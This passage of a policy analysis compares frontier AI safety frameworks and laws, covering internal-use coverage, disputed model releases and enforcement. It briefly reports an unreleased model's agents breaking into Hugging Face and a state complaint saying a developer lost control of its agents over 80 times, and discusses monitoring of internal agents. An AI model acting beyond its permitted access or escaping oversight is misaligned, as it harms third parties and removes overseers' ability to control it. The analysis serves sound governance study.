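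| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Perhaps, for the risk of circumventing oversight | Covered for all its risk categories |
| Google's framework | Approval before high-risk use, if I has reached a research or stealth threshold | Full assessment, unless the release counts as low-risk |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, confidential summaries and incident reports | The same duties, plus a public report |
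| EU rules | Perhaps none, if the company never plans to sell I in Europe | Full duties for models with systemic risk |

Model I probably meets Anthropic's two-part test, because its autonomy score is 17 points above Model A's and the company uses it for AI research. Whether it meets the minimum case is less certain, since the engineer's morning check might mean that the research isn't fully autonomous. Model I's cyber and biology scores are the highest in the company, but they wouldn't bring it into the Risk Report by themselves.

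California's rules require the company to publish a report on reasoning model R, which scores 55 in cyber, but not on I, which scores 88. The state receives a confidential summary about I if the company has assessed the model's internal use. Customers and outside researchers could reasonably believe that A, at 74, is the company's most dangerous model.

Under Google's approach, the overnight experiments would correctly count as high-risk use because they automate AI research. But the company would have to know that the model had reached a research or stealth threshold, and without a planned release it has no fixed date for finding out.

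### When coverage should begin

Evidence from 2026 favours applying safety commitments before a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased.

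The same case is also an argument against a law that bans internal use of a model until a full assessment is complete. OpenAI discovered the failures because its staff were using the model, so limited use under close monitoring is partly a form of testing. Under such a law, the company would have tested the model with the old evaluations, and the failures might have appeared only later, with more people using it.

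The burden on research is also a serious objection. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of roughly 20%, and the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier. A full assessment of every exploratory version would add to this burden and take testers away from the models that staff rely on.

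But both companies have now taken on much of the monitoring work. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would start coverage before a model is finished. Given this monitoring, a short assessment of each heavily used internal model wouldn't add much work.

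Confidentiality and security are better reasons for limiting what developers publish than for exempting internal models. Competitors can learn from a detailed public report how far ahead a company is, and thieves can learn which weights are worth stealing and where the monitoring is weak. California avoids this by keeping the summaries confidential. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, discloses that each redaction exists, and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. It requires outside review if the report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, public or private, at any time.

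Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing parts would change its conclusions, which is a reason to require outside access before a model reaches that threshold. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another way to handle secrets. In a pilot running since November, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards in a secure environment on the company's premises, with agreed procedures for disputes and publication.

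Developers should therefore assess internal models early, report on them confidentially at first, and publish later. The duty could begin when staff give a model tools and access to sensitive systems, or let it help train other models. This would leave out most exploratory versions, which staff test briefly and abandon. In the imaginary company, model I would need short cyber, biology and autonomy tests before it first ran experiments unsupervised overnight. The state would get the results within weeks, and an outside reviewer would see the full evidence. If staff were still using model I heavily after three months, the company would publish a redacted account, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

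## Disputed releases and who decides

Outsiders have challenged how developers applied their safety rules to several releases. Some of these disputes are about whether or when a developer had to publish a report on a model. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, both sides agreed that OpenAI's framework covered the model but disagreed about which safeguards the framework required.

| Release | Question in dispute | Duty | Outcome |
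|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Was it a frontier model? | Publication | No system card |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Could the card follow the launch? | Publication | Card after 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Did an experimental release need a card? | Publication | Card after about three weeks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Which safeguards did a High cyber rating require? | Safeguards | OpenAI promised clearer wording |

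### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside developers on 14 April 2025. TechCrunch reported the next day that the model had no system card. A company spokesperson told the site that OpenAI would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was still in force. OpenAI replaced it a day later. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson answered questions about the missing report by pointing to the scope text of the new framework, which hadn't applied at the time of release. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That was a better defence, because the statement predated the release and GPT-4.1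 probably wasn't that powerful. But under that standard, a company slightly behind its strongest competitor would have nothing to report.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He also thought it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he criticized OpenAI for not being clearer that it had backed away from an earlier promise.

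In its own tests, the security company SplxAI set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with 11 security rules, using the same instructions it had used for GPT-4o. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. These were everyday failures, not help with weapons or major cyberattacks, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 belonged under the Preparedness Framework, but they illustrate the kind of information customers lacked without a system card. SplxAI needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well on the new model, and many businesses would have reused their old ones.

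OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation in May, when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. He wrote that the model matched GPT-4o on standard safety tests, introduced no new ways of interacting with it, and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI also put some of its safety results on a new public web page, but it never published a system card.

Heidecke's comparison with o3 is reasonable for severe risks if GPT-4.1 was also weaker in every dangerous domain. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders couldn't have made that comparison at launch. The comparison also relies on "intelligence", which is a measure of overall ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. A gain that large in programming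 is a good reason to check for a gain in hacking, even if the model is well behind the frontier overall. OpenAI may have checked, but it published no cyber scores at launch.

Under today's California law, whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would depend on its training compute, not on OpenAI's opinion. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used, so an outsider still couldn't tell whether the model qualified.

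### Releases that came before their reports

OpenAI launched deep research, its tool for long online investigations, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. It published the system card on 25 February, as it extended the tool to more customers. TechCrunch later cited the delay as part of a pattern of weaker reporting.

OpenAI said in the card that it had completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. The complaint was therefore about publication rather than testing. The 2023 framework set no deadline for a system card, and neither did OpenAI's voluntary White House commitments from that year, which called for reports on significant new releases. But customers used the product for 23 days without knowing what the tests had found.

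Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI didn't release under its own name until April. The deep research model was also the first that OpenAI rated Medium for cyberattacks, on the four-level scale it used at the time. Readers who saw deep research as only a new ChatGPT feature would have missed that it ran on a stronger model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, called it its most intelligent model, and within days offered it to free users. It published no model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that Google released experimental models in a limited way to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested this one for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

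Google's framework at the time partly supported this position. For models that had reached a capability threshold, it required a governance body to approve the safety case before "general availability", so an experimental release could come before that approval. The Seoul commitments, which Google had signed, call for risk assessment before deployment but don't define deployment.

Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, two months before general availability. Outside experts found it short on detail, and Google later added more information. In its later report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google placed 2.5 Pro below all its main capability thresholds but past the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

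The word "experimental" describes how finished a product is. It doesn't limit how many people can use the model or what they can do with it, so it is a poor reason to delay a safety report. The first external deployment is a much better trigger for a full assessment, and Google's current framework uses it, with an exception for small, low-risk trials.

Both launches would probably count as deployments under California's SB 53, because customers were using the products for their own work. If these models had exceeded the law's compute threshold, a report three weeks after launch would have been late.

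### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming, but that OpenAI held back full access for outside developers and reserved the riskiest cyber uses for vetted professionals.

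OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the High rating as a precaution. The model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out High ability. In one of these tests, which simulates attacks on whole networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for the earlier coding model GPT-5.2-Codex and 47% for the general reasoning model GPT-5.2 Thinking.

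Irregular, an outside evaluator, ranked the models differently. In its simulated network attacks, the general model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 86%. The general model also did better at finding and exploiting software flaws, by 80% to 72%. Irregular used a different harness for the general model, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer that assumes its coding models are its most capable at cyberattacks could overlook a general model that is just as dangerous.

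For a model with High cyber ability, the Preparedness Framework lists three safeguards:

- security controls;
- protection against misuse, for external deployment;
- protection against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy.

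In the system card, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The wording favours the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly. OpenAI put the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column of its table that describes risks, and the column that lists safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI can fairly argue that the condition should carry over, because the safeguards address the risks listed beside them.

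But an appendix to the framework makes it harder to support OpenAI's argument that it didn't need to defend its safeguards because the model lacked autonomy. The appendix lists five kinds of claim that can show a deployment is safe from a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks autonomous ability, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. The appendix therefore treats a lack of autonomy as something the company should demonstrate when it defends its safeguards.

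OpenAI also had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on expert judgement and substitutes, such as a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

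OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both abilities, the misalignment safeguards would probably have applied.

OpenAI had some protection in place because it had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the framework required misalignment safeguards at the High standard, OpenAI probably didn't have them, by its own account.

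A clearer definition of "frontier model" would have settled the dispute over GPT-4.1, but not the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, published a system card for it and added safeguards against misuse. A covered model can still lack a particular protection if the developer interprets the relevant duty narrowly.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and it doesn't appear to have announced any SB 53 action over this model since. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have issued the clarification it promised, as it is still rewriting the whole framework.

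### Later disputes in California

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a new complaint alleging at least three violations of SB 53 that year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

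OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. The cards contained ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks. But the framework has no category for loss of control, so those ratings can't replace all the missing tiers.

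As with GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody disputed that the models were covered. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, though outsiders can't check this. If it did, that would answer the charge that it didn't assess the models as promised, but it would raise the question of whether OpenAI met SB 53's requirement to publish a summary of such assessments.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has focused on the Hugging Face break-in. He announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of the month his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

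The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state further alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies.

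OpenAI said the California attorney general's suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. OpenAI also said it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. The case is at an early stage.

The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws apply regardless of how much compute trained a model, whether it is a frontier model or whether the company has deployed it. This makes them useful against harm from an experimental model, which might fall outside several frontier AI rules. An SB 53 violation could still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

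General laws give a developer little guidance in advance. A company can't easily tell, for example, whether an experiment would amount to a public nuisance. These laws also apply mostly after something has gone wrong, while a testing duty is meant to find the danger first.

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company now thinks the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards".

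### Who decides whether a rule applies

The developer nearly always decides first. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. On capability ratings and safeguards, the group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

The group isn't very independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. But if the group wrongly decides that a model isn't covered, there may be no test results to alert the board.

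California has some influence over this arrangement through a binding agreement that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. "Each model" seems broader than the Preparedness Framework's scope, but what it covers in practice depends on whether an update or a coding version counts as a separate model.

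At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy, make the main decisions, so they decide how to apply terms such as "significantly more capable". Google leaves decisions to "governance bodies". An earlier edition of its framework gave examples, including two Google DeepMind councils, one on the safety of advanced AI and one on responsibility and safety. Outsiders usually don't learn which body considered a particular model or whether its members disagreed.

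It makes sense for the developer to decide first, because it has the weights, the training records and the unpublished test results. But it also has a commercial interest in the answer. If a developer decides that its coding agent is a minor update to its reasoning model, it saves weeks of testing, and the people making that decision may also be responsible for the launch date.

Public authorities can overrule a developer in some cases. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, can reject a developer's argument that its model lacks systemic risk. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. The developer can challenge either decision in the EU's courts. In California, the attorney general decides whether to bring a case under SB 53, and a court decides whether the company broke the law. No California agency approves a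 developer's coverage decision before a release.

### Penalties and misleading statements

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can publish an accusation but can't take OpenAI to court under these provisions.

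The law doesn't make clear how to count violations. The September complaint concerned three releases, each missing four risk tiers. That could mean three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or twelve, with a maximum of $12 million. Either sum would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The unfair competition law has a lower limit of $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total can be far higher.

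Starting in 2027, New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model more, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may worry a developer more than a fine.

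SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the exception, that statement would be lawful if OpenAI sincerely held a reasonable view of an unclear text, even if a court later preferred the Midas Project's reading. But the exception covers only statements, so OpenAI could still face a penalty for failing to follow its framework, although a court might impose a smaller one if the confusion was honest.

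The exception also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because a claim to have complied with one is easier to defend as reasonable. A regulator could reduce this advantage by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. SB 53 doesn't require courts to interpret developers' safety promises this way.

### What outsiders can check

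Outsiders can check dates and documents most easily. Anyone could see that GPT-4.1 had no system card, that deep research's card came 23 days late, and that Astra's card contained no risk tiers. Outsiders can also compare a card with the framework in force at the time, if someone has kept the old version. The facts on which the company based its decision are much harder to check.

| Question | What outsiders can use | What they usually can't see |
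|---|---|---|
| Did the model pass a compute threshold? | Rough estimates | Training records |
| Was it more capable than earlier models? | Public benchmarks and their own tests | Tests on versions without refusals, and scores of unreleased models |
| Did the company follow its framework? | The framework and the system card | The full Safeguards Report and the reasons for the decision |
| Did internal use have the right safeguards? | Whatever the company discloses | Monitoring records and the extent of use |

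Independent testing, such as SplxAI's work on GPT-4.1, helps once a model is on sale, but it can't show what the company knew at launch. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers.

Employees can see more than outsiders. OpenAI's framework lets them raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Such reports may be the most likely way for a regulator to learn about a model that a company wrongly treated as outside the rules.

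Regulators can demand evidence, but a company may resist. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The European Commission can require documents and access to a model for its own evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses. California's attorney general has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.
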